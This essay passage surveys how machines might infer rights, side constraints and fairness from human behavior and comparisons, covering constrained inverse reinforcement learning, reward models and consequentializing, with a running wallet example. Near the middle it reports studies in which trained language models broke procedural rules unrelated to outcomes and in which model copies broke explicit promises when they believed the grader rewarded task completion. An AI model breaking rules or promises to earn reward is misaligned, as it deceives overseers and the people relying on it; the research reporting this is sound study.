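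Whose permission Ana needs also matters. Suppose she once promised her mother never to take a stranger's money. She would leave the wallet in the first four cases, but only her mother could release her from the promise. If the owner's permission is enough, that is evidence that Ana thinks of the right as his.

Another rival motive is a wish to commit as few thefts as possible herself. With this motive, Ana wouldn't steal to prevent five thefts by a gang, so her choices in the table would match those of someone who respects the right. But suppose she steals compulsively, and the $60 would pay for a therapy session that would stop her from taking five wallets next month. She would then steal once to avoid stealing five times, which a side constraint forbids.

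The compensation case is less clear than the table suggests. Someone could believe that the owner only has a right not to end up worse off, and full compensation satisfies that right. Nozick objected to a general policy of letting people violate rights and pay afterward, partly because it still uses the victims as means. So if Ana takes the wallet when an insurer will pay, she may still be respecting a right, but a weaker one than Nozick had in mind.

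In everyday life, people mostly leave others' belongings alone or use them with permission. Fear of punishment, a wish for fewer thefts and respect for rights all predict both behaviors. Cases that could better distinguish these motives are rare or hard to interpret. The learner probably couldn't observe a theft that nobody could ever detect. Rich owners are common, but they may also have better security. People rarely have the chance to prevent five thefts by committing one. An experimenter could plant wallets and vary the owner's apparent wealth, but participants who suspected a test would have a reason other than respect for rights not to steal.

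### A strict constraint or a large penalty?

Even if the learner has ruled out the other motives, it still hasn't determined whether Ana would never steal or would just need a larger temptation.

Suppose the learner has watched Ana refuse to steal on a finite number of occasions. A strict constraint against stealing explains all her refusals, but so does any penalty on stealing that is larger than the most she could have gained on any of those occasions. Such a penalty always exists because the number of occasions is finite. If Ana has left wallets containing up to $500 untouched, a penalty of $501 fits. Her choice when she finds a wallet with $1,000 could distinguish this penalty from a strict constraint, but if she leaves that wallet too, a penalty of $1,001 fits. Her refusals therefore can't show that her constraint is strict, although a single theft would show that it isn't.

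If Ana is Boltzmann-rational, a penalty and a strict constraint predict slightly different behavior even at low stakes, because under a penalty she sometimes steals by mistake. Suppose stealing costs her the equivalent of $200 and k is 0.05 per dollar. She would take a $60 wallet about once in 1,100 opportunities, so seeing her leave a hundred of them provides almost no evidence for either explanation. She would take a $150 wallet 7.6 percent of the time. If she leaves thirty of those, the odds of a strict constraint over the $200 penalty rise about elevenfold. But a $300 penalty would still fit nearly as well as the strict constraint.

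### Learning what people won't do

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is designed to infer the limits within which someone pursues reward. The algorithm is usually given the reward and searches for rewarding things that the person could have done but didn't.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the Boltzmann formula for this purpose. If R is the total reward of a history, its probability is

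P(history) = e^(k·R) / Z if the constraints allow it, and 0 otherwise

Z is the sum of e^(k·R) over all the histories the constraints allow. Forbidding something the person never does makes Z smaller, so whatever the person does becomes more probable. The best single constraint rules out the set of histories with the greatest total probability without ruling out any the learner has seen.

Suppose Ana can leave the wallet and stay where she is (worth 0 to her), take the wallet (worth 2), or move to a colder table by the door (worth −2). With k = 1 and no constraints, she leaves the wallet and stays 12 percent of the time. If she may not steal, this rises to 88 percent. If she does this on all of five visits, her behavior is about 24,000 times as probable with a ban on stealing as with no constraints. With a ban on moving to the colder table, it is only 1.08 times as probable, because she would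 rarely have moved anyway.

Banning both fits best, since staying put is then her only option. A learner that maximized fit alone would therefore forbid everything Ana hasn't done. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the fit no longer improves by much. They tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The learner correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle, but it also wrongly marked three places as forbidden.

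Seeing people pursue different goals also helps. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, trained learners on simulated robots that crossed a maze to reach ten different destinations. A learner that saw only one destination inferred walls that didn't exist, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. A learner that saw all ten approximately recovered the maze. Similarly, if Ana leaves wallets alone when she needs bus fare, when she is hungry and when her rent is due, a ban on stealing explains her behavior better than a lack of interest in any one purchase.

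Identifying a constraint exactly requires much more. In Kim and colleagues' proof, the learner needs as many different optimal policies as there are combinations of state and action, which means 200 policies for 100 states and two actions. The constraint must keep each policy from earning a higher reward, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues think this is too demanding, but they prove that with enough tasks, a learner can on average be about as safe on new tasks of the same kind as the people it learned from.

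These methods succeed in large part because the learner knows the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behavior, so researchers usually assume that the learner can observe the rewards. Even then, several constraints may fit the behavior. In a maze, the designer can give the learner the reward for reaching the exit, but in the café, the learner would have to know how much Ana wants $60. If she doesn't want it, her leaving the wallet is not evidence of a constraint.

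A constraint can make it harder to learn what a person wants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that when people act under safety constraints, their behavior may not determine their rewards even up to potential shaping. If Ana never takes a wallet, no matter how much is in it, we can't learn how much she values money from her behavior around wallets.

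### What a learner gains by assuming strictness

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a broad class of constraints, ordinary IRL can do the same job as methods designed to infer constraints. The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to subtract λ times the cost of a violation from the reward and adjust λ until the agent complies. But a learner that can choose the cost can make it λ times larger from the start, which leaves an ordinary reward that includes a penalty. The paper's simpler method performed as well as or better than earlier ones.

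The penalty and the constraint can still lead to different behavior in a new situation, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. Suppose a shortcut through a stranger's garden is worth 10 to Ana and the public path is worth 9, but she always takes the path. The learner could infer that the garden is off limits, or that crossing it carries a penalty of 1.5, which reduces the shortcut's value to 8.5. Then roadwork lowers the path's value to 8. A learner that inferred the penalty now cuts through the garden, while one that inferred the constraint stays on the path.

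Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared learning a penalty with learning a constraint in general. They estimate that learning the constraint takes 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data, or 100 times as much when the discount factor γ is 0.9. But a strict constraint still holds when violations become more rewarding. They trained both kinds of learner in four grid worlds where the reward for reaching the goal was 1, then moved them to versions where the reward was between 2 and 15 and movement was less predictable. The penalty learners entered forbidden squares, and the constraint learners did not.

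The constraint learners did better because the forbidden squares in the new worlds were off limits whatever the benefit of entering them, so the result doesn't show that people's constraints are strict. If Ana would cross the garden to reach an injured child, the learner that assumed a strict constraint would be the one to predict her behavior wrongly.

Some methods learn soft constraints, which limit the expected total amount of violation instead of forbidding each one. These constraints may suit risks, such as the small chance of hurting someone whenever one drives. They are a poor model of the owner's right to his wallet, because they would allow Ana to steal as long as the expected total stayed within the limit.

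More recent work tries to learn constraints with less danger. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) try to balance caution and reward when the learner can observe rewards but not the cost of violations. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only examples of compliance. Their learner models how actions change the situation, uses the model to generate more rewarding alternatives to what the person did, and treats those alternatives as evidence of what is forbidden.

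This learner can infer a ban on stealing without seeing anyone steal, which is an advantage. But in its main version, it takes the reward as known and assumes that people get as much reward as the constraints allow. When Ana passes up something rewarding out of kindness or forgetfulness, the learner may infer that taking it is banned.

### A right, a habit or a physical limit

A constraint in this sense is something the person doesn't do despite the reward. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 kilometers per hour because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 meters per second squared because its engine can't. Their method treats both limits the same way. If Ana leaves the wallet because it is out of reach, the learner may infer the same constraint as if she had left it out of respect for the owner's right.

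Occasional lapses cause a different problem, because Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every example complies with it. One theft in a thousand visits would prevent it from learning a ban on stealing, even though a person can believe in a right and still violate it in a weak moment. Physical limits are never violated, so the method is better suited to learning them than to learning moral constraints.

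The learner may also put the boundary in the wrong place. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy et al., 2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, a learner recovers the set of situations in which a violation has become inevitable, which includes more than the violations themselves. For example, a driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree also avoids being five meters from it at high speed. The learner can't tell whether the driver's rule forbids only hitting the tree or also being that close at high speed, because both rules lead to the same driving.

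The size of this set depends on the person or machine that the learner observes. Suppose Ana knows that once a wallet is in her hand, she will keep it, so she never picks one up. The learner infers a rule against picking up wallets. A robot that followed this rule would leave a wallet in the rain, even though it could pick up the wallet and return it without violating anyone's rights.

A strict constraint of this kind resembles a right in some ways. It limits what the agent itself does, so an agent that follows it won't steal to stop other people from stealing. But it gives the owner no special role. A designer can add one by including the owner's consent in the description of the situation and letting the learner consider a ban on taking things without that consent. The learner could then find that Ana takes things only with permission. This would rule out a physical limit or a blanket habit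 as the explanation, but fear of punishment could still explain her behavior.

### How people learn moral rules from examples

Children learn that they may not take other people's things, even if they never see anyone turn down a chance to prevent five thefts. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues explain how a few examples could be enough. If several rules fit the examples, a learner should favor the narrowest, because a broader rule would probably have produced a wider variety of examples. Psychologists call this the size principle.

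Suppose a child considers two rules. "Don't take people's things" forbids four kinds of act. "Don't let people's things get taken" forbids the same four and six more, such as failing to warn a neighbor about a thief. An adult points out three violations, all of which involve taking something. If the examples are a random selection of what the rule forbids, their probability is (1/4)³ under the narrow rule and (1/10)³ under the broad one, so they are almost 16 times as probable under the narrow rule. Nichols and colleagues found that adults reasoned roughly like this about unfamiliar rules. Adults tended to infer a rule against doing something when every example showed someone doing it, and they inferred a broader rule when some examples showed people allowing it.

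The narrow rule is closer to a side constraint, and the broad one is closer to a goal of reducing theft. This gives some reason for optimism because the learner can favor the constraint without seeing the gang's offer. Scobee and Sastry's method uses the same statistics but learns from examples of permitted behavior. The size principle then favors the smallest set of permitted acts, so their learner tends to forbid too much.

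However, the child learns from an adult's disapproval, which provides information that Ana's silence about the wallet doesn't. The inference also depends on how the adult picks examples. If adults mostly scold children for acts because failures to act are harder to notice, three examples of taking don't show that the rule covers only acts. A rule against taking things might also come from the adult's authority instead of the owner's right. Examples with consent would also help distinguish these two sources. A child who is scolded for taking a brother's bicycle, but not for taking it after the brother has agreed, has evidence that the brother decides whether taking it is allowed.

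### A right that wins every time

Russell's remark that a victim's right to life trumps a religious belief "every time" raises the same question about strictness. In Gardels's article, Russell qualifies the remark with "by and large" and limits it to killings that the belief requires "for no other good reason". He was explaining how a machine could maximize the sum of everyone's utilities, so he may just mean that a life has a very large weight.

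In a sum, though, the number of believers matters. Suppose each believer would gain 1 unit of utility from the killing and the victim would lose a million. The killing would lower total utility if there were a thousand believers but raise it if there were two million. To protect the victim however many believers there are, Russell's upper bound on the weight of religious belief would have to apply to all of them together. A sum with such a cap would protect the victim from this reason for killing as a constraint would, but other reasons could still outweigh the victim's life.

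The example also shows a limit to learning about rights from one person. A learner that studied only a believer would find a strong preference for the killing and no sign of the victim's right. It could learn from the victim that the victim badly wants to live, but wanting something badly doesn't give a person a right to it, just as the café owner isn't entitled to Ana's umbrella however much he may want it.

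### Modeling people as autonomous agents

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, accepts Russell's idea that machines should learn what people want but thinks they need a different model of people. Wright would have machines treat people as autonomous in Immanuel Kant's sense, meaning that people can act out of respect for moral law and not only to get what they want. On this view, that capacity is also the foundation of their rights.

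Wright's main example is a patient who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows it would be good for her. A machine that tries to satisfy her preferences over whole lives might conclude that she really wants the treatment and manipulate her into having it. A Kantian machine would first respect her refusal and then help her overcome her fear.

A defender of Russell could reply that the patient probably has a strong preference against manipulation, which Russell's machine would take into account. Wright answers that the machine would still be treating her like a child who won't take her medicine. The two machines might often do the same thing, but if the treatment became valuable enough to outweigh her dislike of manipulation, Russell's machine would manipulate her and the Kantian machine would still accept her refusal. This is another example of the difference between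 a constraint and a penalty.

Wright's proposal doesn't make motives easier to identify. Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who might charge every customer the same fair price from duty or because honesty is good for business. Kant doubted that experience could ever establish with certainty that someone had acted from duty alone. A learner that models Ana as autonomous has one more motive to consider when she leaves the wallet, but it has no new evidence that she acted from that motive.

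The proposal could change how a machine acts when it doesn't know Ana's motive. If the owner has a right to his wallet, a machine working for Ana should leave it alone even if she would have taken it. The designer can't get that rule from Ana's preferences, but it could come from the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, since the owner would also have a say in those.

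## Do human comparisons reveal more than human actions?

The learner in the café couldn't arrange for a gang to call off five thefts if Ana took the wallet, but it can describe that scene to her, once with her taking the wallet and once with her leaving it, and ask which history is better. Comparisons can cover events that almost never happen or that nobody should stage. Reward modeling, which trains a model to predict such judgments, therefore has evidence that IRL lacks.

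### Giving a broken promise a score

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(k·G(A)) / [e^(k·G(A)) + e^(k·G(B))]

G is the total score of a history, and a larger k means that raters make fewer errors.

Suppose 100 raters read two histories. In A, Ana finds ten dollars and keeps it. In B, she promises Ben half of anything she finds, then finds ten dollars and keeps it all. Ana ends up with ten dollars and Ben with nothing in both histories, but 80 raters think A is better.

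Training starts with equal scores, so P is 0.5, and adjusts them to minimize

−[80·log P + 20·log(1 − P)]

This quantity is 69.3 at the start and falls to its minimum of 50.0 when P is 0.8. With k = 1, the two scores must then differ by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so making the promise and breaking it lowers the score by 1.39.

A model that received only the final payoffs would give both histories the same score and predict 50 percent however many raters it learned from. Training on outcomes alone has a similar limitation. *RLVP* (2026) reports that language models trained this way on customer-service and system-administration tasks solved them but, in nearly every episode, broke rules that didn't affect the outcome, such as a ban on calling customers outside business hours. On another benchmark, penalizing violations along the way reduced them from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Those penalties covered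 violations a program can verify, whereas human comparisons can also cover conduct that is hard to check automatically.

### Comparing parts of a history

Comparisons can resolve some of the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. Comparisons of complete histories can't separate Ana's selfish reward from the shaped reward that seemed to contain a fairness term, because both give complete histories the same totals. But on the first day alone, keeping is worth 10 and giving 5 under the selfish reward, while keeping is worth 4.6 and giving 5 under the shaped one. If raters judge only that day and k is 1, they would favor keeping 99 percent of the time under the selfish reward and 40 percent under the shaped one.

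Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if the learner knows exactly how often raters would prefer each of any two possible fragments of a history, and the raters' errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known k, then only the rewards for impossible events remain undetermined. Comparisons of complete histories determine less. They identify the reward only up to potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and they don't determine the rewards for events that can't be reached.

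When chance is involved, comparisons of even complete histories reveal more than actions do. Ana's decision to mail Ben five dollars was consistent with three motives, because her choices showed only the average value of the letter arriving or getting lost. A rater can compare those two outcomes directly. If only mailing the money matters, the rater chooses each outcome half the time. If Ben having the money matters, the rater chooses arrival 78 percent of the time, and if his disappointment is the goal, less than 1 percent of the time.

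The result for fragments holds only if raters judge just what they see. A rater who reads about the first day may also imagine and judge the days that follow. Under the shaped reward, this adds 5.4 in later bonuses to the 4.6 for keeping the money, so the total is again 10 and the ambiguity returns.

The theorems also depend heavily on how raters err. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters make more errors when two histories are close in value, so the error rate shows how much better one history is than the other. Raters who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the histories, not the sizes of the differences between them. Suppose they rank the letter's arrival above keeping the money, and keeping the money above losing the letter. That order doesn't show whether mailing the letter is worth a one-in-five risk of loss. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between lotteries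 over histories would reveal the sizes of these differences, up to a common scale and potential shaping, without relying on errors.

If the formula is wrong, the scores can be misleading. For example, 60 raters might strongly object to the broken promise and always choose A, while the other 40 think it makes no difference and pick at random. About half of those 40 would also choose A, for a total of about 80. The score of 1.39 would then mostly reflect how many people object, not how much the promise matters to them. Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to expect any model of human behavior to be free of such errors.

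The theorems also assume unlimited data. If 80 of 100 raters prefer one option, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 88 percent, so the score difference could be from about 0.9 to 2.0.

### Judging fairness without paying for it

Suppose Ben and Carla both say that a stranger who finds ten dollars while with a friend should split the money equally with that friend. Ben would do so himself because his β, which measures how much he dislikes being ahead, is 0.6. Carla's β is 0.1, so she would keep all ten dollars. Their ratings are identical because neither has money at stake. A machine that spent Carla's money according to her ratings would give away five dollars that she would rather keep.

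Carla's lack of a stake can be an advantage. If the machine has to divide money between two other people, her impartial judgment is probably better evidence than what she would do with her own ten dollars. The learner's designers need to specify which of the two it should predict.

People's judgments of gifts seem stricter than their behavior. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how appropriate different gifts were in the dictator game. The estimated rating rose from −0.75 for giving nothing to 0.78 for giving five units, then fell to 0.52 for giving six. When people actually play the game, many give something but less than half.

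The learner could ask Carla to compare histories in which she herself pays, but she wouldn't lose any money by answering. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarizes a long-standing finding in economics and marketing that stated preferences often reflect ideals or socially desirable answers, and may differ from what people choose when they face real trade-offs. To learn how much money Carla would give up for fairness, the learner would have to carry out some of her choices so that she really pays, as experimental economists do.

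### A different question from the one the model answers

Raters may also answer a narrower question than the machine needs answered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the common practice of treating judgments about a particular norm as all-things-considered preferences.

Suppose researchers instruct raters to pick the fairer of two divisions, five dollars each or nine for Ana and six for Ben. If 90 percent of answers favor five each, the reward model scores that division higher by log 9, or about 2.2. The same raters might overwhelmingly choose nine and six if asked which division they would rather bring about, since both people get more. A machine that used the learned score as its overall objective would choose five each, leaving Ana and Ben with five dollars less in total.

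Wording has large effects on people's answers. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 150 people who imagined dividing ten items among four pirates. Some were asked whether their share was acceptable, and 73 percent of their answers were yes. Others could keep their share or swap it with another pirate's. They kept it in 31 percent of cases, which the researchers counted as judging it fair. Someone can find a share acceptable and still want a better one, so a learner that treated the two questions as equivalent would misread at least one set of answers.

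### Three raters and one bonus

Reward models usually pool the answers of many raters, who may have different ideas of fairness. Suppose one of three coworkers, Ana, Ben and Carla, will get a bonus. Three raters compare the candidates, each by a different standard.

| Rater's standard | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it most | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| Who did the most work | Ben | Carla | Ana |
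| Who has waited longest | Carla | Ana | Ben |

Two raters prefer Ana to Ben, two prefer Ben to Carla, and two prefer Carla to Ana. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three the same score. The pooled reward is therefore the same whoever gets the bonus, although every rater has a preference. A trivial consideration, such as whose bank details are already on file, could then decide who gets it.

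Pooling can also turn a strict right into a small penalty. Suppose two raters would never approve of taking a stranger's wallet, and a third always approves if the taker needs the money. The pooled answers are two to one against, which gives the theft a penalty of log 2, or 0.69. If the same raters favor, by four to one, histories in which Ana gets to work on time, her punctuality is worth 1.39. When the reward adds the two scores, stealing a wallet to pay Ana's bus fare gets a positive total, even though two of the three raters would never approve of it.

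One remedy is to learn a separate reward for each rater or for groups of raters who answer alike, much as Bruhin and colleagues sorted students into types. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which learns several rewards and then trains the AI system to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. If each rater values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0, always choosing the same recipient leaves at least one rater with 0, while drawing lots gives every rater an average of 1.

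This requires several answers from each rater. If each rater answered only one question, the data would show only that every comparison split two to one, which could also happen if all the raters were confused. The learner must also put different raters' scores on a common scale, which their answers don't provide. The decision to protect the worst-served group is itself a fairness judgment that the designer has to supply.

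A language model trained on everyone's answers can still fail to reproduce the minority's. Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the human answers about the pirates' treasure. One, Phi-4-14B, improved on the questions about acceptable shares mainly by giving the most common answer, and did not get better at distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Han and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of human data.

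### Do reward models recognize unfair treatment?

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models and analyzed five leading reward models in depth. They turned existing collections of moral judgments into pairs and checked which item in each pair got the higher score, a test where guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | Item that should score higher | Accuracy of the five models |
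|---|---|---|
| Justice | A reasonable claim about how to treat someone, over an unreasonable one | 83.5–90.5% |
| Deontology | A reasonable excuse, over an unreasonable one | 86.1–94.4% |
| Moral Stories | An action that follows an unstated social norm, over one that breaks it | 88.0–95.1% |

These are good results, and they include procedural matters such as excuses for neglecting a duty. But some scores depended on the prompt. On one set of everyday moral cases, the largest model's accuracy rose from 39.4 to 99.6 percent when the prompt included an instruction instead of a general question. The model could evidently tell right from wrong in these cases, but its score didn't always reflect this. A chatbot trained on such scores might learn less about morality than the best results suggest.

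The justice and deontology items come from the ETHICS dataset. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* that factual plausibility or superficial wording is enough to resolve many of its items. They selected 500 items that seemed to require moral judgment and asked people and language models for a verdict and, in three of the five domains, a reason from a fixed list. Three leading models matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time.

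The reasons matched less well. For everyday moral cases, Machidon and colleagues divided the number of principles both annotators cited by the number either cited. The average was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. The models put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping than people did. But the gap between people and models is fairly modest given how much people's reasons differed from one another, and it is less striking than how closely the models agreed with each other.

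Language models also give reasons that resemble rights constraints. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models treated diverting a trolley with a lever differently from pushing a person off a footbridge, and cited rights and the ban on using a person as an instrument. The paper interprets this as a learned representation of how human cultures talk about such cases. The models weighed rights, outcomes and fairness differently across scenarios, so their reasons in one case are weak evidence of a strict constraint in another.

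### Estimating inequity aversion in language models

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open language models play dictator games and fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the models' choices. Most models offered close to half. In eight of the nine models for which they could estimate parameters, the weight on being ahead was between about 1.5 and 3.7, above the limit of 1 that Fehr and Schmidt set for people and far above the human average of about 0.33.

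The exact figures are doubtful, though. Let p be the share of the money that the model offers. Under the formula and the Boltzmann model of errors that Cook and colleagues use, the distribution of offers depends on only two quantities:

- k·(2β − 1), which is how quickly offers become more likely as p rises toward one half
- k·(1 + 2α), which is how quickly they become less likely above one half

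But there are three parameters to estimate. For the model Mistral v0.3, the published values correspond to a β of 1.81, an α of 1.66 and a k of about 3. A β of 0.89, an α of 0.14 and a k of 10 predict exactly the same offers. As long as α isn't negative, β must be at least 0.8 for this model, so the conclusion that it shares more readily than the average person still holds. The dictator game can't determine how much more readily, but games in which the total varies with the choice would help.

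Framing also changed the offers. Llama 4 Scout offered almost nothing when it advised the dictator and about 45 percent when it played the dictator. Models became more selfish when Cook and colleagues hid the social context, for example by presenting the game as a currency exchange. Phi 4 justified its offer by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", although rejection costs the dictator nothing in this game. It may have been repeating what it had learned about ultimatum games.

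*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates β from a model's average offer in actual ultimatum games. Fear of rejection could explain a generous offer in these games, whether the proposer is a model or a human.

### When fairness has a price

Language models' judgments about fairness are often stricter than people's. In the treasure experiment, Han and colleagues found that most models were more likely than people to call a division fair if nobody would prefer another person's share, and less likely to accept weaker standards. When swaps were available, every model made those that benefited both sides in more than 80 percent of cases, while people did so in fewer than half. But a substantial fraction of people sometimes made swaps that helped someone else and left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

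*Outraged AI* (2025) reports that language models that could pay to punish unequal divisions did so more often than people. Their punishment rose sharply when a division moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high, and it responded less to the price than people's did. This may not show a willingness to sacrifice, because a model doesn't get to spend the money it saves. The price may have mattered less to the models' choices because it was only a number in the prompt.

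*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of judgments with behavior. Three open models took 15 tests of preferences, including Kerschbamer's lists and the choices Bruhin and colleagues used, and played three games in which a model's payoff could conflict with its partner's payoff or with the environment. The prompt disclosed the partner's strategy, so the learner didn't have to guess what the model expected.

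All three models weighted their partner's payoff about as much as their own in the tests, but that weight was close to zero in every game. A learner that relied on the tests would have underestimated how much the models earned for themselves in the last round. The estimated weight on inequality was near zero in both settings, but the formula used a single weight for being ahead and being behind, so it could have missed an aversion to only one of them.

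The method could detect concern for others when it was present. The average estimated weight on the partner in the games was 0.05 when Abels and colleagues instructed the models to care only about their own payoff, and 0.93 when they instructed them to care only about the partner's. Preferences fitted in one game also helped predict behavior in the others. The contrast between tests and games is therefore probably real, at least for these models, although neither setting involved actual money.

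Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. These functions predicted new choices with 94.4 percent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the text won.

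If the fitted utilities measured motives, the models should have written better texts for preferred outcomes. Judges who didn't know the outcomes favored those texts 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A direct appeal for effort produced the better text in 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models could improve when asked. They may not have believed the sponsor was real, but harmful outcomes did lower the quality of their writing. The outcomes weren't about fairness between individuals, so the experiment is evidence about inferring motives from judgments in general.

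Models that make the same judgment can also differ in how they act on it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that Claude and GPT-4o both disapproved of a person for saying that a man who performed surgery was more likely than a woman to be a doctor. When the models divided imaginary money, Claude gave that person less, but GPT-4o's disapproval didn't affect its allocations.

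A model may keep its promises for reasons other than valuing them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained copies of a model from OpenAI's o3 line to hold opposite beliefs about what their grader rewarded. Copies from late in the model's training broke an explicit promise only 9 percent of the time if they believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often if they believed it rewarded finishing the task. For copies from early in training, the difference was small. A rater who saw only the copies that believed honesty was rewarded would probably credit the model with respect for promises, just as an onlooker might credit Ana with generosity when she gives in front of her neighbor.

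## Does defining preferences over whole histories make them harder to learn?

Raters could mark Ana down for breaking her promise only because the history they read mentioned the promise. The whole-history reply generalizes this by including in the history whatever people care about. Preferences over such histories can represent nearly every concern discussed so far. But the more facts a preference can depend on, the less we can learn about it from each choice.

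### Turning duties into rankings

Philosophers use the same method to rewrite theories of duty as theories about which outcomes are best. They call this consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that an outcome here includes everything that would be true if the person performed the act. "Ana keeps ten dollars" and "Ana keeps ten dollars after promising Ben half" are therefore different outcomes, and the second can rank lower.

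Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's recipe, which is to take the features of an action that are relevant under a theory and "build them into the consequences". A broken promise, an unreturned favor and a theft each become a bad feature of the history. If the theory bans stealing absolutely, Dreier gives theft priority over everything else, so money matters only when comparing histories with equal amounts of theft. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives a similar example in which each person assigns infinite disvalue to their own lies.

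An absolute ban doesn't fit an ordinary utility function, though, even one over whole histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists the axioms behind such functions, including continuity, which requires a break-even point. If Ana prefers finding ten dollars to finding nothing, and finding nothing to stealing, then some gamble between the ten dollars and a theft must be as good to her as finding nothing. If her ban on stealing is absolute, she would refuse the gamble however small the chance of a theft, so she has no break-even point.

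Side constraints raise another difficulty. In the Encyclopedia's example, common sense is that Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But if broken promises simply make a history worse, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his. The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking, in which their own broken promises count for more than other people's. The philosopher Douglas Portmore defends this by arguing that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. This solution fits the whole-history reply without any changes, because that reply already gives each person a separate utility function.

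Brown proves that the method does not work for some theories. Brown's definition requires one ranking for everyone, which excludes theories that give different people different aims. Howard disputes this in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that constraints like Abe's are consistent with values that are the same for everyone.

Brown's other two limits also apply to one person's utility function. Suppose Ana has promised her only concert ticket to both Ben and Carla. On some theories, whatever she does is wrong, but a complete ranking of a few options always has at least one at the top. Dreier replies that theories that allow such dilemmas are implausible.

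Now suppose Ana thinks it is enough to do 80 percent as well as the best available option. If her options are worth 80 and 100, both are acceptable. If an option worth 120 is added, the option worth 80 becomes unacceptable, but the one worth 100 is still fine. No single ranking fits both cases, because it would have to place the 80 level with the 100 in the first case and below it in the second.

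When a theory does fit, a mechanical procedure can produce the ranking by placing the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcomes of the alternatives it forbids. The ranking agrees with the theory because the procedure starts from the theory, so a learner that doesn't yet know what Ana regards as her duties can't use this procedure.

### The last apple

Politeness can also make a choice depend on what else is available. A guest might take an apple from a bowl of two but decline the same apple if it were the only one left. This breaks a basic rule of consistent choice, that someone who picks an option should still pick it when other options are removed. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made examples of this kind famous.

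Redescribing the options restores consistency. When one apple remains, the guest can take nothing or take the last apple. When two remain, the guest can take nothing or take an apple and leave one for someone else. Taking the last apple isn't an option in the larger set, so the rule doesn't apply. A utility function can assign 2 to taking an apple and leaving one, 1 to taking nothing, and 0 to taking the last apple.

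Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that this rescues the rule only trivially. They cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's warning that, without constraints, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms", which leaves the theory empty.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, agrees that any behavior can be made to fit the theory but sees no problem, because the theory is about how to pursue one's goals, whatever they are, and a person's only goal might be to behave exactly as they do. Schwarz also grants that the theory alone predicts no behavior. This is a good defense of the theory as an account of rational choice, but learning preferences from behavior requires predictions about behavior.

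Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. A learner that knows the norm of leaving the last piece can predict that the guest will also leave the last slice of cake, which it couldn't do if it had only recorded a low value for the last apple.

But the norm may not be the real reason for the choice. Baccelli and Mongin quote Dreier's point that a motive can make someone's choices rational even if the person doesn't have that motive. The person might have left the last apple because it was bruised. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea but would stay home if the host offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the host.

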